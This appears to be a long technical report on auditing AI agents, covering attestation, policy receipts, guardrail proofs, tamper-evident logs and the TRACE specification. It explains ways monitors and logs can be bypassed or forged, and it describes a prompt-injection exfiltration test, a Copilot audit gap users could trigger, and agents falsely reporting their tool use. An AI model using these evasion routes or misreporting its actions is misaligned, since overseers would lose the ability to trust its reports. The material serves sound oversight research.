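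Two further gaps depend on the installation. First, an intruder can attach extra code to kernel functions without changing the structures that the basic checks examine. More thorough products also list these attachments, and the framework requires other products to disclose that they do not. Second, AI software is often written in languages such as Python, which can load new code while running, and the usual hashing of program files may miss that code. The framework also relies on other defences against most prompt injection attacks, which hide hostile instructions in the text a model reads.

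A series of passed checks is still useful evidence, because the checks make a crude change, such as replacing the filter program or loading a hostile kernel module, much riskier for a dishonest operator. The passes are weak evidence that nobody changed a setting in memory, and they do not show what the filter did with any particular draft.

### Records of a single decision

To show that a policy applied to one request, the enforcement point has to make a record at the moment it decides. *CATP*, a system for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, was designed for this. Linfeng Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, describes the sequence:

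1. The agent asks to use a tool, for example to edit a file.
2. A program called a hook intercepts the request before the tool runs.
3. The hook loads the policy, makes its decision, and hashes both the policy and the request.
4. It saves the hashes and the decision to disk, in a log in which each entry contains the hash of the one before.
5. Only then does it allow the request. If it cannot save the record, it refuses.
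6. Later, the operator can issue a signed receipt for the decision, using the hashes saved at the time.

The order ensures that no request goes ahead without a record and that the receipt refers to the policy the hook used, even if someone has since edited the policy file. The hook added about 85 milliseconds to each call on the test computer, so an agent that made its calls one after another could make no more than about 12 a second.

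Zhou looked for ways a correctly signed receipt could mislead. The original checking program accepted five kinds of receipt that contradicted their own supporting evidence, because it did not compare all the copied details with the log. Adding the missing comparisons fixed this. The software for Codex also recorded commands ambiguously. It joined the parts of a command with spaces, so no later check of the record can distinguish an order to delete one file called "old letters" from an order to delete two files called "old" and "letters".

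By default, the system may allow a request that matches no rule. If the hook finds no policy file, it checks nothing, so someone could turn off enforcement by removing the file. The receipts are reliable only if the computer, hook and signing key are honest, which Zhou assumes. A hospital under suspicion would therefore have to run the hook in a TEE or have an outside party run it. Zhou also says that a receipt does not prove that the tool carried out the action.

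An auditor can check more if the policy is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same decision. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes policies of this kind so that a third party can repeat a decision from the recorded inputs. If a language model makes the decision instead, a rerun could give a different answer, and the auditor may have to rely on the recorded decision. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a receipt that contains the policy's version number and hash and is signed by both the agent and the enforcement service.

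### Requests that avoid the enforcement point

A thousand valid receipts show that a thousand drafts went through the filter, but another draft may have bypassed it, for example if a doctor used a test page that calls the model directly. Anyone who claims that the filter screened *every* draft is therefore also claiming that no other route existed.

Security engineers call an enforcement point a reference monitor if every relevant action has to pass through it and nobody can tamper with it. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, states that its mathematical guarantees hold only if all the relevant messages, file writes and handovers to other agents pass through a point that the monitor covers, and the agent cannot change the policy or issue its own approvals. Even then, the monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from the policy. If the committee's rules mention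 discharge summaries but not referral letters, the filter could work as designed without ever screening a referral letter.

A monitor can be running and still miss part of the work. METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more capable models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

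What a monitor can detect depends on where it is placed. One that checks only tool calls may detect that an agent is trying to run a script, but not which files the script will open. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks system calls, the requests that every program makes to the operating system when it opens a file or a connection. It blocks a forbidden call before the operating system carries it out, and the rest of the script can continue. Some calls are checked against a fixed policy, and a language model evaluates the others based on the task. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor where data enters and leaves the machine, and checks every channel in both directions. It can also delay an action until it has enough information to decide whether to allow it.

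The operator can produce evidence about the routes messages can take as well as the filter. In Thomas and colleagues' email system, the operating system's policy lets only the receiving program use the restricted network and only the sending program use the open one. Each program in between can read only from the one before it and write only to the one after it, apart from a folder for logs and errors. Because the attestation covers this policy, it is also evidence that messages had no other route through the system.

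The hospital could similarly let only the filter program write summaries to patients' files, and include that permission in its attestations. The auditor could then compare the 3,100 summaries from March with the filter's records. If the filter had records for only 3,040 of them, the other 60 would need an explanation. A draft that someone printed straight from a test page would appear in neither count, so the attested permissions would also have to block the test page from reaching the model.

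### Proof-of-Guardrail

In March 2026, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, combined a hardware report with a record of each response. A guardrail, in their use, is software that checks an agent's tool calls or answers, either against fixed rules or with another model. They had in mind a developer who offers an agent online, says that it has a guardrail, and does not want to reveal how the agent works. Their method has six steps:

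1. The developer puts a public, open-source guardrail inside a wrapper, a program that handles everything entering and leaving the agent. The wrapper can handle the agent's tool calls too.
2. The wrapper starts in a TEE, which measures it.
3. The wrapper loads the private agent. The measurement does not cover the agent, so the developer can keep it secret.
4. A user sends a request. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains a response.
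5. The TEE signs a report that contains the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the request and the response.
6. The user calculates the expected measurement from the wrapper's public code, checks the signature, and compares the hash with the text they sent and received.

The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a byte of the signed report in 100, and the response in another 100. The user's check detected every change.

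Running in the TEE made the agent's responses and the guardrail's checks 25% to 38% slower. A typical response in one test took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing each report took another tenth of a second, and checking it took about 5 milliseconds. The rented machine cost 19 cents an hour, more than 18 times as much as a small ordinary one, because the whole guardrail had to fit in protected memory. At the hospital's volume, these delays and costs would not be a serious obstacle.

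The method fits the hospital's content filter well. If the wards had saved a signed report with every summary in March, the auditor could check in April that the approved filter had run on each summary. Physical attacks would remain a risk, as with any hardware-signed report from the basement.

Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising their proof as a proof of safety. The guardrail may run and still make the wrong decision. In their tests, a guardrail based on the model Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged as unsafe was safe. If the hospital's filter performed like that, 46 of every 100 unsafe drafts would reach the wards, each with a valid proof that the filter had screened it. The test used conversations collected for research on toxic language, so a medical filter could do better or worse. The hospital would need to measure its filter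 on medical drafts and give the auditor the results along with the proofs.

A dishonest developer can also exploit the guardrail's mistakes. The guardrail's code is public, so the developer can test the private agent against it until harmful answers get through. The researchers give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting valid proofs. They recommend that users accept only guardrails that have done well in research and hostile testing.

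A security flaw in the wrapper could also let the private agent run commands inside the TEE and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing the developer to load only text instructions, not program code. In their tests, the wrapper sent requests to outside companies that ran the agent's model and Llama Guard. The report could show which service the wrapper was supposed to call, but not which model answered. The hospital's servers have no internet connection, so the hospital would have to run the filter's model locally and could then attest that model too.

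### Changing the answers without changing the weights

A filter removes or blocks text after the model has written it. Other software can influence which words the model chooses, and the weights digest does not cover that software either. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) describes how an operator can add hidden instructions to each prompt, choose which documents the model sees, alter the values inside the model as it runs, or adjust the probabilities of the next word.

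The last method is the easiest to write down. If the approved model gives a word *w* the probability P(*w*), a steering rule can give it a score *s*(*w*) and multiply:

P′(*w*) is proportional to P(*w*) × exp(*λ* *s*(*w*)),

where *λ* sets the strength of the rule. The software then divides by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Systems that put hidden watermarks in AI text already adjust probabilities in a similar way on a large scale.

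In the earlier one-word example, the approved model described a patient as "stable" 60% of the time and "improving" 40%, while the retrained copy said "stable" 30% of the time and "improving" 70%. If a rule halves the approved model's probability of "stable" and multiplies its probability of "improving" by 1.75, the approved model gives exactly the same answers as the retrained copy, and its digest still matches the developer's.

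Camargo proves in general that, for any given prompt, a steering rule can produce any set of probabilities, as long as the original model gives some probability to each answer the operator wants. An auditor who can see only the answers therefore cannot tell whether an unusual pattern comes from the weights or from a rule applied afterwards. The hospital's auditor is in a better position than most, because comparing the hospital's answers with those of a reference copy of the model can reveal a difference that checking the digest alone would not. The auditor can then ask for the rest of the software.

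Steering can also depend on who is asking. Camargo describes a rule that steers users more strongly if they seem likely to accept its message. In the hospital, a rule could apply to the wards' accounts but not to the auditor's.

To make such rules visible, Camargo proposes that the TEE sign a statement of this form:

R = Sign(H(weights), H(inference policy), H(sampler), H(serving code), time).

H is a hash function. The inference policy includes any steering and filtering rules, and the sampler settings determine how the software picks a word from the probabilities. The operator would also keep a signed, tamper-evident log of every change to these policies, and independent auditors would compare the attested settings with the declared ones. Camargo suggests a fuller version could include hashes of the hidden instructions and the documents the model consults. The operator can then show that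 nothing changed between the evaluation and the wards without revealing the contents.

These commitments would reveal a new steering rule, but not a fault in the approved software. The compiler error that affected Claude in 2025 would have passed if the faulty code was the declared version. The signed statement also does not show whether a declared rule is a good one. If the hospital openly used a rule that made its summaries less likely to mention surgical errors, every hash could match, and the safety committee would still have to decide whether to allow the rule. Camargo's paper is conceptual and presents no evidence that any major company secretly steers its models for political or commercial reasons.

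## Records of which data an agent read

The hospital's ward-access rule lets the agent open only the records of patients on the requesting ward. The agent could have broken this rule even if the approved model wrote every summary in March and the filter screened each one. To check whether it did, the auditor needs a log of which patient records the agent opened.

"Reading" a record can mean several things. Suppose a doctor on Ward 3 asked the agent for a discharge summary, and the auditor suspects that the agent read the record of a patient on Ward 5. The agent may have had permission to open that record but never requested it. It may have requested the record and been refused. Or it may have received the record but used nothing from it in the summary.

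Access settings establish which records the agent was permitted to read, if the hospital can show that the settings were in force. If the agent's database account could not open Ward 5 records, the auditor needs no log to rule out the agent reading them through that account. Similarly, OpenAI's agent could not have found individual claims in the Medicare portal, because the portal held none. Showing that the agent requested or received a record requires evidence from the run. Receipt matters most for the patient's privacy, because the text has then reached a system that should not have it.

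It is hardest to establish whether the model used the record. A saved prompt can show that the record reached the model, but not that it affected the answer. The auditor could rerun the model without the record and compare the summaries, though shortening the prompt may in itself change the wording. It would be much better evidence if the summary mentioned an allergy found only in the Ward 5 record.

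### Five records of a single read

One read can leave traces in five places:

| Record | Who writes it | Who could falsify it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | The model, as ordinary text | The model itself, or anyone who can edit the text | Anything the model leaves out |
| Harness log | The software that runs the agent's tools | Whoever controls the harness or its files | Reads by scripts that the agent starts |
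| Gateway log | The program that passes the agent's requests to the data | The gateway's administrator | Requests that take another route |
| Operating system's trace | A monitor on the agent's machine | That machine's administrator | Reads from other machines, and often the contents of encrypted traffic |
| Data store's log | The database that holds the patient records | The database's administrator | Reads of copies kept elsewhere, and who was using a shared account |

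In a small hospital, the same two or three people may administer everything in this table except the model, so the five records would be much less independent than they look.

The agent's account is the weakest, but the hospital can test it against the others. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that makes a receipt for every tool call. The software that runs the tool records the tool's name, hashes of its input and output, the number of results and some key facts, then signs the receipt with a secret key that the model does not have. A checking program then compares the claims in the agent's answer with the receipts.

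If the hospital's agent ended a summary by saying it had read only the ward's own records, a receipt for a Ward 5 record would contradict that claim. Basu tested the system on 1,800 made-up cases in four languages, and 1,200 of the cases contained a false claim.

| False claim in the agent's answer | Share detected |
|---|---|
| It used a tool that it never used | 94.2% |
| It found nothing, when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
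| A fact differs from the tool's output | 89.1% |
| The number of results is wrong | 87.6% |
| A guess appears as something the tool reported | 82.3% |
| It cites a web page that it never opened | 78.4% |

The system wrongly flagged 4% of the honest answers and added less than 15 milliseconds to each response. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six types average 87%, and each type had the same number of cases. The check also relies partly on the model to label its own guesses as guesses.

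These receipts help a user decide whether to believe the agent. They are less useful to an outside auditor, because the same secret key both makes and checks the signature, so the hospital could have forged any receipt it hands over. Public-key signatures would let the auditor check receipts without being able to make them, but the hospital would still hold the private key and could still forge receipts.

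An operating system's trace can show file reads that the harness never logged, such as those made by an agent's script. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that follows an agent's program and every program it starts. The monitor also captures the agent's messages to the model before encryption and the model's replies after decryption, then links each reply to the actions that follow it.

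In one test, a web page contained a hidden instruction that made a coding agent read a file of the machine's user accounts and send it to an outside server. The monitor recorded every step from opening the page to sending the file. Across three programming tasks, the monitor slowed the agent by 2.9% on average.

The same method would show that the hospital's agent connected to the database at 09:15, but not necessarily whose record it fetched. To identify the record, the monitor would also have to capture the database traffic before it is encrypted. And an administrator of the agent's machine could turn the monitor off.

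The database's own log is the best place to record which data an agent read, because every read of the live records reaches the database, whichever route it took. The log would not show that an agent searched last night's backup.

### What a reader can learn from the harness's log

In practice, an investigator often has only the harness's log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 widely available agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log written by the framework itself, and the other thirteen kept no such log. A language model made these judgements from the source code, quoting the file and line for each. A model from another company also found no framework that keeps an independently checkable record.

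They then ran five harnesses on 14 programming tasks and gave the logs to language models and human readers. Three models read the logs from 140 of the runs and correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 91%, 74% and 81% of them. The models were much worse at noticing changes to the logs. To test this, the researchers copied each of 115 logs and removed, changed or added one item in the copy.

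| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Genuine logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Suppose an auditor puts the odds that a log is genuine at 9 to 1 and asks Claude Sonnet 5 to check it. The model would pass 95% of genuine logs and 51% of altered ones, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 and raises the odds only to about 17 to 1. The alterations were careful, and the model would catch clumsy ones more often.

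Logs can also lack the detail needed to answer a particular question. Solozobov (2026) built 64 artificial cases for *DEMM-Bench* and removed or garbled parts of the evidence in most of them. The questions covered eight subjects, including which data, files or accounts an agent touched. A rule that accepted any case with a trace of the decision was wrong in 75% of cases, and one that accepted any signed or chained record was wrong in 50%. These rules were deliberately crude, and the percentages depend on how Solozobov built the cases, but an auditor could easily make the same mistake. A signed log of every database request could be genuine and still omit the patient's number.

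### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A hash chain makes it harder to change a log after someone has written it. Suppose the hospital's log contains four reads by the agent on Ward 3:

- A: 09:14, patient 3041
- B: 09:15, patient 5107
- C: 09:31, patient 3077
- D: 09:40, patient 3102

Patient 5107 is on Ward 5, so B is the read that someone might want to hide. The logging program calculates a hash for each record that also includes the previous hash:

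*h*1 = H(A)

*h*2 = H(*h*1, B)

*h*3 = H(*h*2, C)

*h*4 = H(*h*3, D)

If an administrator changes B to patient 3017, *h*2 changes, and so do *h*3 and *h*4. An auditor who received the original *h*4 that morning can tell that the log has changed. But if nobody outside the hospital has a copy of *h*4, the administrator can recalculate the last three hashes, and the new chain will look valid.

A Merkle tree uses the same records but combines their hashes in pairs:

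*left* = H(H(A), H(B))

*right* = H(H(C), H(D))

*root* = H(*left*, *right*)

The root covers all four records. To prove that C is among them, the hospital gives the auditor C, H(D) and *left*. The auditor hashes C, combines that hash with H(D) to get *right*, combines *right* with *left*, and compares the result with the root, all without seeing the other three records. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million records needs about 20 hashes.

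*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these methods in a logging system for agents. Each entry can include the action the model proposed, the policy decision, any human approval, what actually ran and what it changed. The system groups entries into Merkle trees and periodically publishes a short hash on a public blockchain, where the operator cannot later change it. The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions.

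| Type of tampering | Hash chain alone | With Merkle trees | With a published hash as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an entry | 9 of 10 detected | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Changing the order | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain alone could not reveal changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. Recording an entry typically took about 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes. If the hospital's agent opened five records for each of March's 3,100 summaries, the log would have 15,500 entries and take up about 8 megabytes.

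### Reads that nobody wrote down

If the harness never records B, it can still build a valid chain from A, C and D. Numbering the entries would not reveal the omission, because the harness numbers only the entries it writes. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system. They suggest that running the tool gateway in a trusted execution environment (TEE) would make it harder to bypass, but they have not built this.

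Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness called aider, then made the harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed its own check in all 28 runs. They also found gaps they had not created. SWE-agent, a popular research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and asks again, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, calls were missing from the logs of 19 of its 28 runs with one model.

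The audit log of a commercial service, Microsoft 365, had a similar gap in 2025. Companies use this log to see who opened which files, including through the Copilot assistant. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* is a first-hand account by Pistachio, the security-training company that reported the fault. On 4 July, the company noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the expected record of access. A user could cause this on purpose by asking Copilot not to include a link to the file. The heise online article *AI assistant* reports that such a request produced only an empty log entry, and names Zack Korman, a start-up's chief technology officer, as the finder.

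Pistachio reported the fault to Microsoft immediately. On 2 August, Microsoft replied that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that Pistachio could publish from the day after the fix. Microsoft rated the fault "important" but did not give it a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, because customers would receive the fix automatically. By Pistachio's account, Microsoft said on 14 August that it had no plans to tell customers. Pistachio did publish, and OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) lists press coverage from 20 August.

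Automatic repair is a reasonable argument against asking customers to install anything, but it doesn't help a customer whose July log is missing entries. Pistachio found the fault by accident while testing a product that uses the log, so other users may have triggered it without knowing. Pistachio also says that another researcher, Michael Bargury, disclosed the fault a year earlier. Nobody has published a count of the missing entries.

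Datadog Security Labs found a different gap in the logs for Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Some changes to an agent's settings did not produce the log entries described in Microsoft's documentation. In both cases, a hash chain over the log would not have revealed that the record was incomplete.

### Stopping an operator from showing two histories

Suppose the hospital keeps two versions of the four-record log. It gives the one with patient 5107 to its own privacy officer and the one with patient 3017 to the auditor. Each version has a valid chain and a valid root, so neither reader alone can detect that there are two versions.

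A separately administered witness can prevent this. The witness is a program, run by someone outside the IT department, that keeps the latest checkpoint of the log. A checkpoint is a signed statement of how many records the log contains and what its root is. The procedure could work like this:

1. At 09:20, the log contains A and B. The hospital sends the witness a checkpoint with the root *left*, and the witness signs it.
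2. At 09:45, the log contains four records. The hospital sends the new root and the value *right*.
3. The witness calculates H(*left*, *right*), using the *left* it kept. If the result equals the new root, the first two records have not changed, and the witness signs.
4. The auditor and the privacy officer accept only a recent checkpoint with the witness's signature.

If the hospital replaces B after 09:20, it can't find a value of *right* that makes step 3 work. The witness sees only hashes, never a patient's number. The protection holds only if both readers use the same witness or their witnesses compare checkpoints, since the hospital could otherwise show each witness a different history. The hospital must also send checkpoints often. A change made before the first checkpoint goes unnoticed.

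Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* describes a commercial gateway with a witness of this kind, which the vendor planned to release by the end of September 2026. A customer can let a separate risk team or an auditor control the witness, and can run it on a network with no internet connection, which would suit the hospital's offline servers.

Publishing hashes on a blockchain is another option. Bindschaedler and colleagues projected a cost of $2.30 for 100,000 entries in batches of 100, using one of the cheaper networks. They consider this worthwhile mainly when the parties have not agreed in advance on someone to trust. A hospital and its auditor can agree on a witness, so they probably don't need a blockchain. At 15,500 reads a month, a batch of 100 would also take almost five hours to fill, which is too slow, so the hospital should send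 checkpoints at fixed intervals instead.

### A second record from outside the harness

A witness protects what is in the log. To find what is missing, the auditor needs another record of the same events, made by different software. Dai and colleagues call this a second writer. In their experiment, all traffic between the harness and the model went through a separate program that copied it. Another part of the system recorded every process that started and every file that changed. The harness could not write to either record.

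They compared this outside record with the harness's log. Anything only in the outside record was an omission, and anything only in the log was an invention or a change. The main test used 84 new runs, with all the rules fixed beforehand. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs, so passing it has a likelihood ratio of about 33. The ratio was 1.9 for a pass from Claude Sonnet 5 and about 3.9 for one from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the highest of the readers above. Passing the comparison would raise the auditor's odds from 9 to 1 to about 300 to 1, though 66 alterations are too few for a precise estimate.

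An earlier test on five log formats caught 109 of 115 alterations. It also flagged 37 of 115 genuine logs, even with the exceptions the researchers had planned. Most of those 37 logs contained a final tool result that the harness never sent back to the model. After the researchers allowed for such cases, only one false alarm remained. Anyone who adopts the method will probably need to spend time on similar exceptions.

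They also gave a language model the rules and asked it to write made-up text that would pass. All 65 attempts with new text failed. All 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log passed, but this stopped working when the researchers changed one line so that each sentence in the outside record could match only once. In a harder experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the traffic record contained the same false result. The process record revealed the change in all 11 cases.

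The hospital would need to adapt this design. The experiment's second record covered only files that changed, so the database's log would have to show what programs read. The researchers also checked their record against the model company's own copies of 708 calls. All of them matched, which ruled out later changes by whoever ran the experiment. A hospital that runs its model in the basement could not make this check, because no outside company has a copy of its calls.

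### Comparing the counts

Suppose the harness and the gateway each logged 40 reads of patient records one morning, while the database logged 43, all under the agent's account. An auditor with only the first two logs would see matching counts and no sign of the other three reads.

The auditor should match individual reads as well as totals. If the harness left out one read and recorded another that never happened, its total would still be 40. Matching is easiest if the harness gives each request a random number that the gateway and the database also record. Without that number, the auditor has to match reads by time and patient number, and may be unable to distinguish two reads of the same patient made a second apart. The auditor must also check that the logs count the same thing, because one request through the gateway can cause several database queries.

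| Harness | Gateway | Database | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | An ordinary read |
| No | Yes | Yes | The harness failed to record the read, or someone removed the entry |
| Yes | Yes | No | The gateway refused the request or answered from a stored copy, or the database's log is incomplete |
| Yes | No | No | The request failed early, or the harness invented it |
| No | No | Yes | The read bypassed the gateway, or someone else used the agent's account |

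In this example, 40 reads appear in all three logs and three appear only in the database's log. Either the agent made those three by another route, such as a script, or another person or program used the same credential (the account's password or key).

The operating system's trace could show which explanation is right. If it shows the agent's script connecting directly to the database at those three times, the reads bypassed the gateway. If the database recorded connections from a different machine, another user is more likely, perhaps a nightly report set up years ago with the same password. If the hospital kept no trace and the database did not record where connections came from, the auditor may never find out, but could still use the three patients' numbers to check whether the reads broke the ward rule.

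A read that is missing from every log will not appear in the comparison. This could happen if the agent read a copy of the database on a test server. The auditor should also ask where copies exist and who can open them.

### Why each agent needs its own identity

The three unexplained reads are hard to resolve because the database identifies an account, not the person or program using it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Dolabehera Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which decides whether that party may take the requested action. The review argues that a credential alone is not enough for authorisation, because the system also has to know whose authority the agent is using, for which task and within what limits.

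Suppose all the wards in a hospital share one agent account that can open every patient's record. A nurse on Ward 3 asks the agent about a neighbour who is a patient on Ward 5. The nurse's account can't open that record, but the agent's can, so the database allows the request. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad permissions uses them for someone who lacks them.

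If each ward's agent has its own account, limited to that ward, the database can refuse requests for other wards' data. The record should also name the person who asked the agent for the data. Traefik Labs' gateway uses credentials that name both the person and the agent, so a customer can give an agent fewer rights than the person it works for. If one agent starts another, the second should get its own account, or its reads will appear under the first agent's name.

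With separate accounts, the nightly report could not have used the agent's credential unless someone had copied it. Reads made with a copied credential would still look like the agent's. Credentials that expire after one task would limit how long a stolen copy works.

### The privacy cost of a complete log

The most useful log for an auditor could be the worst for patients' privacy, because a full copy of the agent's traffic with the model contains the text of every record the agent received. The hospital would then have a second collection of patient records, possibly with weaker access controls than the first, and the people who investigate software faults could read it. Even a short log can be sensitive, since an entry showing that the cancer ward's agent opened a named patient's record reveals a good deal about that patient.

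For the ward rule, the hospital can leave out most of the text. The auditor needs the patient's number, the ward that requested the record, the person and agent involved, the time, and whether the database returned the record. A hash of the returned text would let the hospital show later exactly what the agent received. Hashing the patient's number alone would hide very little, because someone could hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this.

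Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each entry with a separate key. An auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand gets three keys, decrypts those entries, and checks them against the published hashes. But the operator derives the keys for a batch from one batch key, so a court that obtained the batch key could open every entry in the batch. To erase old entries, the operator must destroy or replace the batch key as well as the individual ones. The researchers say that whether this satisfies European data-protection law depends on the circumstances.

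This arrangement also lets the hospital refuse to hand over a key, or claim to have lost it. The auditor would know from the hash that an entry existed but could not read it. An agreement made before the audit should therefore specify who holds spare keys and when the holders must release them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor how the system works. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 puts a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

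Article 12 lists required log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Their logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. For other high-risk systems, the Article has no such list requiring an entry for every patient record an agent opens. Bindschaedler and colleagues also note that it does not require cryptographic protection against tampering. An ordinary log that the hospital's administrators can edit might therefore satisfy Article 12 and still be weak evidence for the auditor.

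The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets the current dates. The duties apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. A system in use before the relevant date is generally exempt until someone significantly changes its design. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

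The hospital's agent may not be high-risk. It could fall outside both lists if it only drafts summaries for a doctor to correct, but it might count as a medical device if it recommends treatment. If the agent is high-risk and the hospital keeps its logs for only the six-month minimum, an auditor who arrives in April can still examine the logs from March, but they may be gone by the time a patient complains a year later.

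## Joining the evidence into one signed record

Suppose the hospital had collected good evidence in March: an attestation with the approved weights digest, a signed hash of the content filter's rules, and a database log that an outside witness had followed. The auditor could find nothing wrong with any of the three and still not know whether they describe the same machine, moment and request.

For example, the hospital might have two servers. Server 1 runs the approved model with the filter off, and server 2 runs the altered copy with the filter on. If the hospital hands over the model report from server 1 and the filter report from server 2, both reports are true, but no summary both came from the approved model and went through the filter. The database log does not reveal the problem, because both servers read the same database.

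### What ties the records together

The records need details in common that the hospital cannot add afterwards. Each of these details prevents a different mix-up:

| Shared detail | How it works | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Software creates a key pair inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). The attestation includes the public key, and the private key signs every later record | Combining records from two machines |
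| Nonce | An outsider sends a random number, and the attestation includes it | Reusing an old attestation |
| Request number | The ward's software gives each request a random number, which the model server, the filter and the database all record | Combining records of two requests |
| Hashes of the text | The signed record includes hashes of the prompt and the finished summary | Changing the prompt or the summary later |
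| Time | Each record includes the time, and an outside witness notes when it arrived | Combining records from before and after a change of settings |

A request number is weak evidence unless it is part of a signed record, because an administrator could copy a genuine number into a false log entry. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* defines a "signed envelope" that holds a message, a nonce, a timestamp, the sender's identity and a signature. Two of the hospital's programs could use it to check each other's messages, but it would not convince the auditor because the signature is an HMAC. As with Basu's tool receipts, the weakness is that the same secret key both makes and checks the signature.

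The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Its 28 July 2026 release stopped grouping an agent's calls into sessions. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) explains that any call can now go to any copy of a server, so no single component handles the whole interaction. The evidence for each call therefore needs its own identifier. The release also specifies a common format for identifiers that follow a request from one program to the next. These identifiers help an operator find related log entries, but the operator still writes those entries.

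### Where TRACE came from

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a specification for putting evidence about an agent's software, policies and tool calls into one signed record. The company OPAQUE introduced it in June 2026 at the Confidential Computing Summit, which OPAQUE created. On 25 August the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, announced that it would govern the specification. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute also helped develop it.

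In its announcement that day, OPAQUE made the argument mentioned earlier, that owning the weights and the infrastructure does not prove that the approved model ran. It drew a similar lesson from the break-in at Hugging Face, where written policies and sandbox settings did not prove which controls had stayed in force.

The argument is sound, but Siddique, who leads TRACE, is chief platform officer at OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, and AMD and Intel sell chips that provide it. Siddique proposes that anyone should be able to produce the evidence with free, open tools, while a commercial authority vouches for it, much as companies issue certificates for websites. Siddique acknowledges that such an authority could concentrate power, and that a format governed in practice by its largest user tends to change to suit that user's needs.

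The governance arrangements have already changed once. The original announcements named an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, as host of the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) reports that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of the coalition.

### What a TRACE record contains

AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* (2026) includes a sample record for an imaginary agent that processes payments. The record's fields contain measured values, declared values and labels, which differ in how much they prove. A measured value is one that hardware, or software the hardware has measured, calculates from the thing itself. A declared value is one that someone supplies and the software copies into the record. A label is a category that someone has assigned.

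| Field | Value in the sample | Kind of value | What the auditor still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights digest | A hash for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Apparently declared | Whether that model answered |
| Runtime measurement | A hash from an AMD TEE | Measured | What the software loaded after starting |
| Policy hash | A hash of the rule files | Measured, if approved software calculated it | Whether the rules were adequate |
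| Enforcement mode | "Enforce" | A setting, which a measurement can cover | Whether any calls avoided the rules |
| Data class | "Confidential" | Label | Which records the agent read |
| Tool transcript | A hash and a count of three calls | Calculated from the calls that the software recorded | Whether there were other calls |
| Appraisal | "Affirming" | A verifier's judgement | Who ran the verifier, and which rules it applied |
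| Log entry | A link to a public registry | Checkable in the registry | Whether the logged record was true |

The weights digest is the most puzzling field. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a closed model, so only Anthropic and perhaps the cloud companies that host it can hash its weights. The payment company's TEE can measure the software that calls the model, but not files on another company's servers. The sample does not identify who calculated the digest. If Anthropic published one, the payment company could copy it into every record, but the copy would show only which model the payment company expected to use.

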